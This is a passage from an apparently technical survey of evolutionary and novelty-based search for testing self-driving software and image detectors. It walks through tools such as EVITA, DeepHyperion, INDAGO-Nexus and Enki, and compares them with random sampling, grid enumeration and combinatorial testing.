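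Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that directly rewards collisions and traffic offences. They ran each tool ten times per setting. On five highway and suburban maps with FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, EVITA triggered more interactions, and more types of them, and found more kinds of collision. On a city map with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it found 53 collisions to DoppelTest's 30. The researchers classed collisions by point of impact, relative speed and angle, and by this measure EVITA found 14 kinds to DoppelTest's 4.

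Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The Apollo result doesn't fit that explanation. EVITA found over three times as many kinds of collision there as DoppelTest, even though the two tools triggered about the same number of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. Something else in the method must have helped, perhaps the preference for fewer cars or the freedom to start them at speed. DoppelTest starts every car from rest, but Cavaleri and colleagues report that their results held when they reran EVITA that way. The comparison is therefore decent evidence for EVITA as a whole but weaker evidence for rewarding interactions.

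### Novelty alone

A reward is *deceptive* when raising the score can lead the search away from the goal. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) illustrates this with a maze full of dead ends. If the search rewards a robot for ending up near the exit, the highest scores short of success may be in a dead end just behind the exit wall, and any route out of it lowers the score at first.

In driving, a search for the smallest gap may also reach a dead end by settling on a traffic jam, where the car is one metre behind the next and closing at 0.1 metres per second, so a collision would take 10 seconds. A junction where another car is 20 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second leaves only 1.3 seconds, but scores far worse because the gap is larger. Rewarding a shorter time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, fixes this problem. However, the tester has to notice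 the problem first, and the next one may be harder to notice.

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search removes the goal. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Stanley thought of it while breeding pictures on Picbreeder, where users pick the parents of each generation. He was evolving an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A search that rewarded resemblance to a car would probably never have passed through an alien face.

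The usual novelty score of a context is its mean distance to the k nearest behaviours that the search has already recorded:

novelty(g) = (1/k) × Σ ‖b(g) − bᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest bᵢ

Here b(g) is the behaviour vector for context g. Suppose the vector holds a braking delay and a smallest gap, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the archive contains (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). With k = 2, a new context that produces (0.2, 0.9) is 0.1 from each and scores 0.10. One that produces (0.7, 0.3), a late brake and a narrow gap, scores 0.78. Once that context is added to the archive, a second one with the same late brake would score much lower.

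Novelty search cannot get stuck on one failure, because repeating a failure scores almost nothing. It also has no preference for failures, so a car that stops for no reason on an empty road is as novel as one that fails to stop for a child. This can help it find faults that few testers would think to write into a formula, such as unexplained stops, but it can just as easily use up its test runs on harmless oddities. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) points out that the size and shape of the behaviour space can greatly affect performance. For example, if a tester adds the time of arrival to the behaviour vector, the search will collect many drives that differ only in when they ended.

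### Different contexts or different behaviours?

The tester can also measure distance between contexts, comparing genomes instead of behaviour vectors, and the two choices lead to different test suites.

Three raindrops at the left edge, the right edge and the top of the lens, all well clear of any traffic, are very different contexts, so a search that rewards differences between contexts will keep all three. The detector gives the same correct answer each time, so a search that rewards differences in behaviour will keep only one. Two drops whose positions differ by 2% of the image width are nearly identical contexts, but they produce very different behaviour if one hides a parked car and the other doesn't.

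Rewarding distance between contexts spreads the tests evenly over the parameter ranges. The program can compute this distance without running the system, but a space-filling sample would achieve much the same spread. Rewarding distance between behaviours requires running the system on every candidate, but it gathers tests around the places where the system's response changes, which is why Enki rewards differences in how a network behaves. It can also hide different causes of the same failure. If glare and a raindrop make the detector miss the same car in the same way, the second one found looks like a repeat, and the developers may fix only the first.

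*EvoDriver* evolves the controller of another car that shares the road with the vehicle under test, and scores each controller by how novel a response it draws from that vehicle. Each controller is a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of conditions and actions, so evolution works on small programs instead of lists of numbers. This suits manoeuvres that a fixed genome leaves out, such as abandoning a lane change halfway. In scenarios that include a merge lane and an angled intersection, the search found undesirable behaviours of the vehicle under test, many of them edge cases. The project presents the tool as a proof of concept and argues that novelty spares testers the bias and tuning effort of hand-written objectives, but this is only partly true because someone still has to choose which measurements count as a response.

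### The worst case in every cell

*Quality-diversity* search looks for candidates that are both dangerous and varied. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The tester chooses a few features and divides their ranges into cells, and the program keeps only the most dangerous candidate it finds in each cell.

The version by Zohdinasab and colleagues finds the cell by multiplying each feature by a constant and rounding down. With fog density and sun height both running from 0 to 1 and a constant of 10, a context with values of 0.43 and 0.18 belongs in cell (4, 1). The program then repeats four steps:

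1. It picks a filled cell at random and takes the context in it.
2. It mutates that context slightly.
3. It runs the system and computes the features and the fitness.
4. It stores the new context if its cell is empty or if the context scores better than the one already there.

Contexts compete only with others in their own cell. If cell (4, 1) holds a drive in which the car came within 0.6 metres of the lane edge, a new context in that cell with a margin of 0.2 metres replaces it. Cell (8, 1) may hold a safe drive with a margin of 1.5 metres, which stays because the search has found nothing worse under those conditions. Ordinary selection would soon eliminate that safer drive in favour of the one with the 0.2-metre margin. The search also picks each parent from a random cell, regardless of its score.

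The finished map shows where the system fails and where the search found no failure. A cell with no failures is weaker evidence than a failing one, because the search may have tried only a handful of contexts there. A high failure rate can also be unreliable if it comes from few tests, so Zohdinasab and colleagues call a combination of features highly likely to fail only if over 80% of the tests in its cell failed and the lower end of the confidence interval is above 65%.

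DeepHyperion was tested on a simulated car whose neural network steers from camera images, with roads as the operating contexts. In 10-hour runs it found between 140 and 213 failures on average, depending on the features. DeepJanus, an earlier search tool that also rewards diversity, found 5. On a map whose two features were the car's average distance from the lane's centre and the variability of its steering, DeepHyperion found failures in 53 cells and DeepJanus in 5. Some of the difference arises because DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar roads that the car handles differently, rather than trying to fill a map.

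The results depend on the choice of features. Zohdinasab and colleagues had people rate examples by eye, then looked for formulas that matched the ratings. For handwritten digits, their second test case, a formula for gaps in the pen stroke had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings. The best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, so they dropped that feature. For the roads, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.66, so a cell labelled "sharp turns" holds some roads that people would call gentle.

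*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) notes that fixed cells also let designers compare maps made under different constraints, whereas the groupings change from run to run in a related method that combines novelty with local competition. With fixed cells, a tester could map a detector before and after retraining and compare the two maps cell by cell. But MAP-Elites cannot add a new kind of cell during the search, and the number of cells multiplies with each feature. Two features with ten bins each give 100 cells, and five give 100,000, which is more than most testers could fill when each evaluation is a simulated drive.

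### Danger and difference as two objectives

A tester who cannot name good features in advance can give NSGA-II or a similar algorithm two objectives, one for danger and one for difference from the contexts already kept. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) did this in *The Pursuit of Diversity* with the tool INDAGO-Nexus. Its predecessor, INDAGO, uses a surrogate model, a fast learned model that predicts from a context how likely the system is to fail. INDAGO evolves contexts to raise that predicted likelihood and runs only the final choices in simulation. INDAGO-Nexus adds a second objective, the average distance to the contexts it has already selected, and uses dominance to balance the two.

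They compared the tools on three agents trained by trial and error: one parks a car among other parked cars, one makes a simulated humanoid robot walk, and one drives a car along a track. To count distinct failures, they grouped failed runs with similar movements. They also measured how evenly the failures were spread over groups of similar contexts and over groups of similar behaviours, where 0 means all fell into one group. The table gives medians over 50 runs.

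| Agent | Tool | Distinct failures | Spread of contexts | Spread of behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INDAGO | 5 | 0 | 49 |
| Parking | INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 64 | 62 |
| Humanoid | INDAGO | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| Humanoid | INDAGO-Nexus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-driving car | INDAGO | 3 | 62 | 34 |
| Self-driving car | INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 57 | 72 |

For the parking agent, the second objective led INDAGO-Nexus to find fewer failures in total, 10 against 14.5, but 40% more distinct ones. For the self-driving car, the number of distinct failures rose by 83%, though results varied a lot between runs. For the humanoid, it did not rise. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to a hard test case, but their measure may be partly responsible. They tracked only the robot's vertical movement, and most falls probably look alike on that measure.

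INDAGO-Nexus rewards differences between contexts, yet in the self-driving car case its failing contexts were no more varied than INDAGO's, while the resulting behaviours were far more varied. In the parking case, both were more varied. Testers therefore can't assume that rewarding varied contexts will produce varied behaviour, or that they can judge the variety of one by measuring the other.

INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure sooner for all three agents, by 18% for parking, 36% for the humanoid and 67% for the self-driving car. The last figure needs some caution because Bartlett and colleagues ran a few of the self-driving configurations on a different machine, where they finished considerably faster, and don't say which ones.

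### Checking that the reward tracks failure

Any reward other than failure itself is a *proxy*, something the search can measure in place of what the tester wants. Neuron coverage is a well-known example. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, treated a neural network somewhat like a conventional program in which every line should run at least once. It rewarded inputs that activate neurons no earlier test had activated:

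coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

If earlier tests activate 600 of 1,000 neurons and a new picture activates another 30, coverage rises from 0.60 to 0.63. But those 30 need not have anything to do with a mistake. Harmless noise may activate unusual neurons while the detector still finds every car, and a drop that hides a cyclist may activate nothing new, because the network responds as it would to an ordinary empty road.

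Arif and colleagues tried four versions of neuron coverage as the only reward for their image classifier. Under one measure of fidelity, the best version eventually found 90.0% of the true Pareto front and the worst found 49.6%, while their own method found 99.3%. Under another measure, the best version tied with their method at 99.3%. The tie means little because the budget allowed five times as many proposals as there were combinations, so an unguided search could have found the whole front by trying everything. The 49.6% result is more informative because that reward kept the search from finding about half of the front.

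A tester can check a proxy before using it in the main search. The tester draws perhaps 200 contexts at random, runs the system on all of them, and records both the proxy score and whether the system failed. If the system fails in 10 of the 200, and 6 of those failures are among the 20 contexts with the highest proxy scores, the failure rate in that group is 30%, compared with 5% overall, and the proxy is worth following. If only 1 of the 10 failures is in that group, the proxy has done no better than chance. When failures are too rare to appear in the sample, the tester can use a graded outcome instead, such as the share of cars that the detector misses.

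This check needs repeating during the search, because the search pushes the proxy to values that a random sample seldom reaches, where it may no longer predict failure. For example, least distance might predict failure well in a random sample of traffic and still lead the search into the traffic jam. Inspecting the highest-scoring contexts every few generations helps, as does comparing the search with random sampling on the same budget.

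The table matches rewards to what the tester wants to learn.

| Purpose | Reward | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure quickly | One graded measure of danger, such as time to collision | High scores in safe situations; many copies of one failure |
| Find failures under fair conditions | Damage and fidelity as two objectives, sorted by dominance | Unfair contexts at the end of the front; separate weaknesses lost because other contexts dominate them |
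| Find many kinds of failure | Danger together with difference from the failures already kept | A count of "kinds" that depends on how the program groups them |
| Find behaviour that nobody thought to specify | Novelty of behaviour alone | Budget spent on harmless differences |
| Map behaviour across conditions | The worst case in each cell of a feature map | Features that don't match what people mean by them; cells with too few tests |

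## Running the search: raindrops on a camera lens

Enki, the tool from Langford's dissertation, searches for contexts that make a neural network behave differently than it did in earlier ones. Langford and Cheng published it in 2021, so the networks they tested are now old. It is still a good example to follow step by step, because the dissertation gives the algorithm, the settings and enough of the statistics for a reader to check the results.

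### What the tester supplies

The tester gives Enki a set of photographs, the parameters and ranges of the condition, and the measurements that make up the behaviour vector. Langford used two sets of photographs:

- CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures, 32 pixels square, each showing one object from ten categories such as car, ship or deer. The network chooses a category, and it is right for 91% of the unaltered test pictures.
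- KITTI's street photographs can each contain many objects, which the network has to find and label. On unaltered test pictures its *recall*, the share of the real objects that it finds, is 88%.

The largest raindrop in the CIFAR-10 search has a radius of 9 pixels and covers about a quarter of the picture, while the largest in the KITTI search has a radius of 123 pixels and covers about a tenth. A drop can therefore do more damage in CIFAR-10, where each picture also has only one object to hide.

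The behaviour vector combines three kinds of measurement:

- *F-scores*, one for each category. For cars, precision is the share of the network's "car" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual cars that it labels as cars. The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- *Neuron coverage*. Langford counts a neuron as active if its output is above zero.
- The *activation pattern*, a list with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one.

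These measurements differ greatly in length. Two contexts can be at most √10, or about 3.2, apart on ten F-scores, but a difference in just 100 neurons puts them √100 = 10 apart. Unless the tester weights the measurements differently, the activation pattern can dominate the novelty score, and the search will then mostly collect contexts that activate different neurons, whether or not the network's answers differ.

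### One generation, step by step

The four numbers in a raindrop's genome stand in the order horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur.

1. **Random start.** Enki draws ten genomes at random. The archive is empty.
2. **Selection.** The contexts compete in small tournaments, and those with more novel behaviour tend to win and become parents.
3. **Single-point crossover.** Enki cuts both parents at the same random place. If the parents are (0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7) and the cut comes after the second number, the child is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7), a small drop where the first parent had a large one.
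4. **Creep mutation.** Each number in the child has a 14% chance of shifting up or down by a random amount, at most 20% of its range. In a KITTI photograph, that can move the drop sideways by up to 248 pixels.
5. **Evaluation.** Enki adds the child's raindrop to a sample of training pictures, runs the network on all of them and records the behaviour vector.
6. **Novelty ranking.** It computes each context's mean distance to the three nearest behaviours in the archive.
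7. **Archiving.** Contexts whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enter the archive. If the archive is then too large, Enki discards the members that add least to its diversity.

Steps 2 to 7 then repeat. The order of the numbers in the genome affects step 3. Every cut separates the first and last numbers, so a child never inherits both horizontal position and blur from the same parent. Horizontal and vertical position are adjacent, so only one of the three possible cuts separates them. This is useful because together they determine what the drop covers.

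After the search, Langford measured the damage on separate test pictures, so the results don't depend on quirks of the pictures used in the search. A single evaluation with a sample of 1,000 pictures requires running the network 1,000 times.

### Ranking two raindrops by hand

The following numbers are invented, and the behaviour vector holds only accuracy and neuron coverage. The archive contains four behaviours, and two new raindrops compete. Under raindrop A, the network has an accuracy of 0.88 and a coverage of 0.49. Under raindrop B, both are 0.40.

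| Behaviour in the archive | Distance from A (0.88, 0.49) | Distance from B (0.40, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.50) | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| (0.85, 0.48) | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| (0.60, 0.45) | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| (0.20, 0.30) | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| **Mean of the three smallest** | **0.11** | **0.30** |

Each distance is a straight-line distance. For example, the distance between A and the third behaviour is √((0.88 − 0.60)² + (0.49 − 0.45)²) = 0.28. B has the higher novelty score, so Enki gives it priority as a parent. The low accuracy under B does not in itself raise its score. If the archive were full of contexts with accuracies near 0.40, the ranking would be reversed.

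Now suppose the archive can hold only four contexts. Adding B makes five, so the archive must drop one. Scored against the others in the same way, (0.60, 0.45) has the lowest value, 0.2540, and (0.85, 0.48) the next lowest, 0.2542. The archive therefore loses its only context with middling accuracy and keeps two near-copies, (0.90, 0.50) and (0.85, 0.48). This happens because averaging over three neighbours hides a single close copy. With one neighbour, each near-copy would score 0.05 and the archive would drop one of them. In an archive of 50, a pair of near-copies can survive for the same reason, but groups of four or more cannot easily do so, because every member then has three close neighbours.

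### The settings and what they imply

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Population | 10 contexts |
| Generations | 50 |
| Archive | 50 contexts |
| Selection tournament | 3 comparisons |
| Neighbours in the novelty score | 3 |
| Mutation rate | 14% for each number |
| Largest mutation | 20% of the parameter's range |

Ten contexts over 50 generations come to about 500 evaluations, and the archive keeps at most one context in ten.

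At this mutation rate, the chance that mutation leaves all four of a raindrop's numbers unchanged is 0.86⁴, or 55%, although crossover can still make that child a new combination. When Langford varied only the brightness of the picture, the genome had a single number, so crossover had nowhere to cut it and 86% of the children were exact copies of a parent. With these settings, a run of 500 evaluations tries only about 80 different brightness levels, including the ten random ones at the start. A tester with one parameter should raise the mutation rate, or skip the evolution and step through the range.

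### The two comparison methods

Langford compared Enki's archives with random contexts and with an older tool, DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which looks for pictures that make a car's neural network steer wrongly. DeepTest starts from a recorded picture, applies two randomly chosen alterations, such as blur and rotation, and checks whether the result activates neurons that no earlier picture activated. If it does, DeepTest saves the altered picture and tries the same alterations again on it. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to another picture.

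The method is good at raising coverage. Starting from 100 photographs, it activated 88% of the neurons in one network with 254 generated pictures. Altering the same 100 photographs without guidance, in seven ways at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 pictures but activated only 75% of the neurons.

The case that coverage helps find mistakes was weaker from the beginning. To support it, Tian and colleagues correlated coverage with steering angle in three networks and found correlations of 0.78 in one but −0.10 and −0.11 in the others. Steering angle also doesn't measure error, since a sharp turn may be correct.

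DeepTest also differs from Enki in tying each set of alterations to one photograph, so a developer learns that the network performs poorly on that picture when it is altered in that way. Enki applies each context to every picture, which lets a developer look for general patterns, such as which drop sizes reduce the network's performance most.

### What the search found

Langford ran the three methods on brightness, contrast, raindrops and all three effects combined. The table shows how many percentage points worse the network did on Enki's test set than on each of the others.

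| Condition | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against DeepTest | KITTI recall, against random | KITTI recall, against DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Combined | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Enki's tests were the hardest in all eight cases. The margins of around 50 points for brightness and contrast are the least useful, because both ranges include black and plain grey pictures, on which every network fails. A random brightness level usually leaves the picture legible, but a search for varied behaviour tends to find the narrow band of near-black pictures where accuracy collapses. The raindrop margins are smaller but more informative about the networks, because most drops leave something to recognise.

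On KITTI, Enki's lead was smaller under the combined condition than with raindrops alone, a first sign that adding sources of uncertainty may weaken its advantage.

Langford also plotted the archived raindrops during the search. In the first generation they were scattered over the picture in all sizes. By generation 30 the archive had filled with large drops near the centre, because these produced the widest spread of accuracy. Whether they hid the object depended on their exact size and position, while small drops and drops near the edge nearly all left accuracy high. The importance of large central drops is not surprising, but the search found it without being given that information in advance.

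This result may not carry over to a car, however. The plot shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose pictures usually have their one object in the middle. In a street photograph, the pedestrian who matters may be standing at the kerb, near the edge of the frame. A developer could reuse the method but would need to repeat the search on pictures from the car's own camera.

### Why neuron coverage did not lead to failures

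For raindrops, Langford found no strong correlation between neuron coverage and accuracy. Coverage barely changed from drop to drop, probably because a drop alters only a small part of the image. Rewarding coverage therefore gives the search almost no guidance.

For brightness and contrast, mistakes and neuron coverage were strongly correlated, but in the opposite direction to the one DeepTest relies on. Dark and grey pictures send weaker signals through the network, so the contexts that caused the most mistakes activated the fewest neurons. Rewarding coverage should therefore steer a search towards the easy pictures.

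The results fit that explanation only in part. On KITTI, DeepTest's pictures were easier than random ones by 3.4 points for brightness and 5.0 for contrast, as expected. On CIFAR-10, they were slightly harder than random, by 2.5 and 3.8 points. In KITTI's combined condition, where the correlation was again strong, they were 3.9 points harder than random and almost as hard as Enki's. Something other than total coverage must have helped DeepTest there. It may have helped that DeepTest fits its alterations to each photograph separately, which gives it many more chances to find a damaging one.

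In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) note that several studies had questioned neuron coverage, and they turn to the diversity of the test cases instead. Enki does measure coverage, but it tries to find contexts that range from low to high values, so it can find failures without anyone knowing in advance whether they occur with many active neurons or few.

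### How many trials were there?

Langford reports at least ten trials of each method. The published statistics allow a check. A paired *t*-test divides the mean difference d by its standard error, which is the standard deviation s over the square root of the number of trials n:

t = d / (s / √n), so n = (t × s / d)²

For KITTI raindrops against DeepTest, d is 7.37, s is 1.20 and t is 13.78, which gives n = (13.78 × 1.20 / 7.37)² = 5.0. The same calculation for every comparison gives:

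| Condition | CIFAR-10, against DeepTest | CIFAR-10, against random | KITTI, against either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Contrast | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Raindrop | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Combined | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Two of the CIFAR-10 comparisons come out one trial short of the reported ten, and the KITTI comparisons come out four to six short. A reported p-value also suggests fewer than ten trials. For the combined condition against DeepTest, the dissertation gives t = 4.40 and p = 0.01. A one-sided test with that t-value gives p of about 0.01 for four trials and about 0.001 for ten.

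Most of the KITTI results still hold. A difference of 7.37 points with a standard deviation of 1.20 is convincing even from five trials. The exception is the comparison with DeepTest in the combined condition, where the 95% confidence interval from four trials runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. Enki probably did better there, but by too little to matter when choosing a tool.

Another limitation is that Langford tested only one network design on each of two datasets, so these *t*-tests can't settle whether Enki has a similar lead on other detectors. More trials would not help, because repeating the search shows only how much its results vary for a given network and dataset.

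### Harder tests are not likelier ones

The archive's average depends on which contexts the search kept, so the margins don't measure how badly rain affects the network. Suppose that 95% of all possible drops leave accuracy at 90% and the other 5% cut it to 30%. Random drops then give an average accuracy of 87%, while an archive that takes half its contexts from each group gives 60%. The network and the rain are the same in both cases, so the 27-point gap comes entirely from what the archive kept.

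Langford says the archive doesn't account for how likely each context is. Random contexts don't represent real weather either, because the program draws them evenly from ranges the tester picked.

The published margins also don't show how much of Enki's advantage comes from evolution and how much from filtering. Enki's 50 contexts are the most varied of about 500 that it evaluated, while the random contexts were not filtered. A stricter comparison would evaluate 500 random contexts, apply the same novelty ranking and keep the top 50. If those were nearly as hard as Enki's, most of the advantage would come from filtering and little from crossover and mutation.

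Enki rewards only novelty, so its archive holds easy contexts that expose no failure as well as hard ones. This mix is useful for retraining the network, which Langford later did, and for seeing where the network starts to fail. A tester who mainly wants failures could add the loss of accuracy to the novelty score, a combination that *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls novelty-augmented optimisation.

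### Recognising a stalled run

Langford stopped every search after 50 generations. A fixed limit is the usual practice, but the tester can't tell from it whether the search had found everything it could or had got stuck.

In other evolutionary searches, the common warning sign is a best score that stays the same for many generations. Zhou (2025), in *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, argues that this does not necessarily mean the search has reached even a local optimum, a point better than everything close to it, as people often assume. Zhou ran six algorithms on three functions, letting the best solution go unchanged for up to 1,000 generations. The slope at the final points was still steep, although it would be zero at an optimum. The functions were deliberately difficult, with extremely fine ripples, so the experiment shows that a plateau can mislead but not how often it does.

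Novelty search doesn't even have a best score to watch. A context's novelty depends on what is already in the archive, so new contexts tend to score lower as the archive fills, even in a healthy run. Langford plotted the novelty of the archive's own members instead. In a raindrop search their mean novelty rose over the generations while the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed, which means that the archived behaviours were moving apart and becoming more evenly spaced. If the curve goes flat early, the tester should find out why. Four other quantities are worth recording in each generation:

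- the number of contexts that entered the archive;
- the number of new kinds of behaviour, which the tester can count by dividing accuracy and coverage into tenths and noting each cell the search reaches for the first time;
- the distance between the genomes in the population;
- the number of children that are exact copies of earlier contexts.

Counting new cells is close to an established stopping rule. *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Kitamura and Tanabe, 2026) describes a version that divides the space of scores into boxes and ends the search after a set number of generations without a good solution in a new box. Counting new archive entries is a less reliable guide to when to stop, because a context can enter by being slightly farther from its neighbours than the one it replaces, without adding a new kind of behaviour.

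Nearly identical genomes suggest *premature convergence*, in which the population gathers in one part of the search space before exploring the rest. But *Freezing Mechanism and Topology Dependence of Information Flow Structure* (2026), on a related method called particle swarm optimisation, points out that diversity can also fall as a normal part of converging on a solution. In Enki's case, ten similar drops may be useful if they lie at the edge of an object, where a small shift determines whether the network detects it.

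It is therefore safer to require two signs of a stall at once. In *Route-Phasing-Split-Encoded Genetic Algorithm for Multi-Satellite On-Orbit Servicing Mission Planning* (2026), the program treats the search as stalled only if even a candidate near the bottom of the ranking scores within 0.5% of the best, and the best score has not improved for a set number of generations. It then replaces most of the population, for example 90%, with different candidates. For Enki, the equivalent would be ten similar behaviours together with no new cells for, say, ten generations.

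A search can stall while appearing to make progress. If the archive is too small, it drops old behaviours, and the search can then find them again and treat them as new. *BR-NS* (2021) suggests detecting this by checking whether areas the search has already visited become less novel over time, as they should. A tester who has saved every behaviour vector can, for example, score the contexts of generation 10 against the archive of generation 40. If they score as novel as they did at first, the search is probably revisiting old behaviours.

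The archive size needed depends on the problem. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, used a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. With archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries, the search failed to cover the whole spiral in 1,000 generations, and it succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000 entries. This is less of a concern for Enki, whose archive holds 50, because Enki removes the entries that add least, whereas Salehi and colleagues removed entries at random. Straight-line distance is also poorly suited to a spiral, because two points on neighbouring turns are close together in space but far apart along the curve.

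When the search seems to have stalled, the tester can check whether anything is left to find by evaluating 50 random contexts and scoring them against the archive. If several exceed the novelty threshold, the search has missed whole regions, and the tester can add those contexts to the population and continue. If none does, the missed regions probably make up less than about 6% of the context space, since a larger share would have shown up in 50 draws at least 95% of the time. The check adds 50 evaluations to Enki's budget of 500. It can't rule out a small failure region, so a second run from a different random start is also worthwhile, particularly if the first archive contains only one kind of failure.

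Stopping too late wastes evaluations, but Kitamura and Tanabe penalise stopping too early more heavily because it leaves behaviours undiscovered. *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES* (2026) examines 11 automatic stopping rules for another widely used evolutionary algorithm and finds that most of those meant to detect convergence or divergence trigger too late under their default settings. The delay is tolerable when each evaluation is a batch of photographs, but when each is a simulated drive lasting several minutes, the extra generations can take longer than the random check.

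## Cost compared with enumeration, random sampling and combinatorial tests

Enki's search for raindrops takes about 500 evaluations. A raindrop has four parameters, so a grid with ten values for each has 10,000 contexts. At one minute per evaluation, testing every context on the grid (*exhaustive enumeration*) takes about 167 hours, while Enki's search takes about 8.3. Testing 500 random raindrops also takes about 8.3 hours, so evolutionary search is worthwhile only if it finds more than a simpler method does with the same number of evaluations.

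### Why a grid is a weak rival

The time saved over enumeration depends on how many values per parameter the tester chooses for the grid. With five values, the grid has 625 contexts and takes 10.4 hours, not much longer than the search. With 20 values, it has 160,000 contexts and takes 111 days. A drop can sit anywhere on the lens, so no number of values is the correct one, and a tester can increase the apparent saving by making the grid finer.

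The grid's 10,000 runs also try only ten horizontal positions, 1,000 times each. Suppose the detector fails whenever the centre of the drop lies in a vertical strip covering 5% of the image's width. Neighbouring grid positions are 11% of the width apart, so a strip placed at random has a 55% chance of falling between two of them, where all 10,000 runs would miss it. Of 500 randomly placed drops, about 25 would land in the strip.

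Enumeration makes sense when each parameter has only a few settings and the tester needs a complete answer. Arif and colleagues needed one to judge their search, which had to try 464 to 1,157 of their 1,296 combinations (35.8% to 89.3%) to find the complete Pareto front. That saves 11% to 64% of the runs needed for enumeration. Finding every member of a front is a strict target, though. Their image benchmark has 27 combinations on its front, and testing the grid in random order would take about 1,250 runs on average to find them all.

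### What random sampling can find

*Random sampling*, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws each context independently from the context space. If the failure region takes up a share p of that space, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and N draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share of the context space that fails | Chance of a failure in 500 random runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Time at one minute per run |
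|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 100% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 99.3% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 29,956 | 21 days |

For small p, the third column is roughly 3/p.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Going from four parameters to 40 makes a grid too large for any test budget, but it changes the number of random samples needed only if it changes the share of the space where failures occur. This is the main reason to compare evolutionary search with random sampling on an equal budget rather than with a grid.

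Random sampling is also informative when it finds no failures. If 500 random contexts produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that failures take up less than about 0.6% of the context space. An evolutionary run without failures doesn't provide such a bound, because the program chose its contexts based on earlier results instead of drawing them independently.

### When near-failures point towards failures

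Evolutionary search can find a failure in fewer tests than random sampling when the system's behaviour gets gradually worse on the way to the failure. For example, a car might crash in 0.1% of the context space. That region might sit inside a larger one, 1% of the space, where the car brakes very late, which in turn sits inside a region of 10% where it brakes slightly late. Random sampling would need 1,000 draws on average to hit a crash. A search that could stay inside each region once it had found it would need about ten draws for each of the three steps, or about 30 in all.

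No real search does as well as that, because the borders of a region aren't known in advance and many children of a good parent fall outside it. The reduction in tests still comes from this mechanism.

Some failures can't be predicted from the scores of nearby contexts. Suppose a planning program contains a division that fails only when two cars have exactly the same speed. Nearly equal speeds cause no trouble, so the scores in those contexts don't show that a failure is close. A search for small gaps between vehicles finds this fault only by accident. It may do worse than random sampling, because many of its runs test contexts close to ones it has already tried.

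Evolutionary search also gains little when failures are common. If the system fails in 5% of contexts, random sampling needs 20 runs on average to find the first failure, and an evolutionary search spends its first 10 or 20 runs on a random population. Evolutionary search therefore helps most when failures are rare but near-failures are not. It is a poor choice when the score is deceptive, which is why the damage-only search of Arif and colleagues did worse than random.

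### Covering every pair of conditions

*Combinatorial testing* is a more serious rival than the full grid. It rests on the observation that a failure often needs only a few parameters to take particular values, whatever the others are. A *t-way* test suite therefore contains every combination of values for every choice of t parameters. For t = 2, engineers call it pairwise testing. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

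| Test | Rain | Night | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the car fails whenever it rains at night, test 4 exposes the failure. But all four tests pass if the car fails only when it meets a cyclist in the rain at night, because no test combines all three conditions.

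Pairwise testing saves more as the number of parameters grows, since one test covers many pairs of parameter values. *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) gives the example of software that must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, where ten tests cover all the pairs. Its model for testing an automatic emergency brake has 39 parameters, so a single test covers 741 pairs, and 993 tests are enough to cover all 71,337 pairs. Covering every combination of three parameters takes 34,634 tests. At one minute per test, covering the pairs would take about 17 hours and covering the three-way combinations about 24 days.

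Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, describe the strength t needed for driving functions as an open question. They cite research on servers and databases in which strengths of four to six were enough to reveal all the faults.

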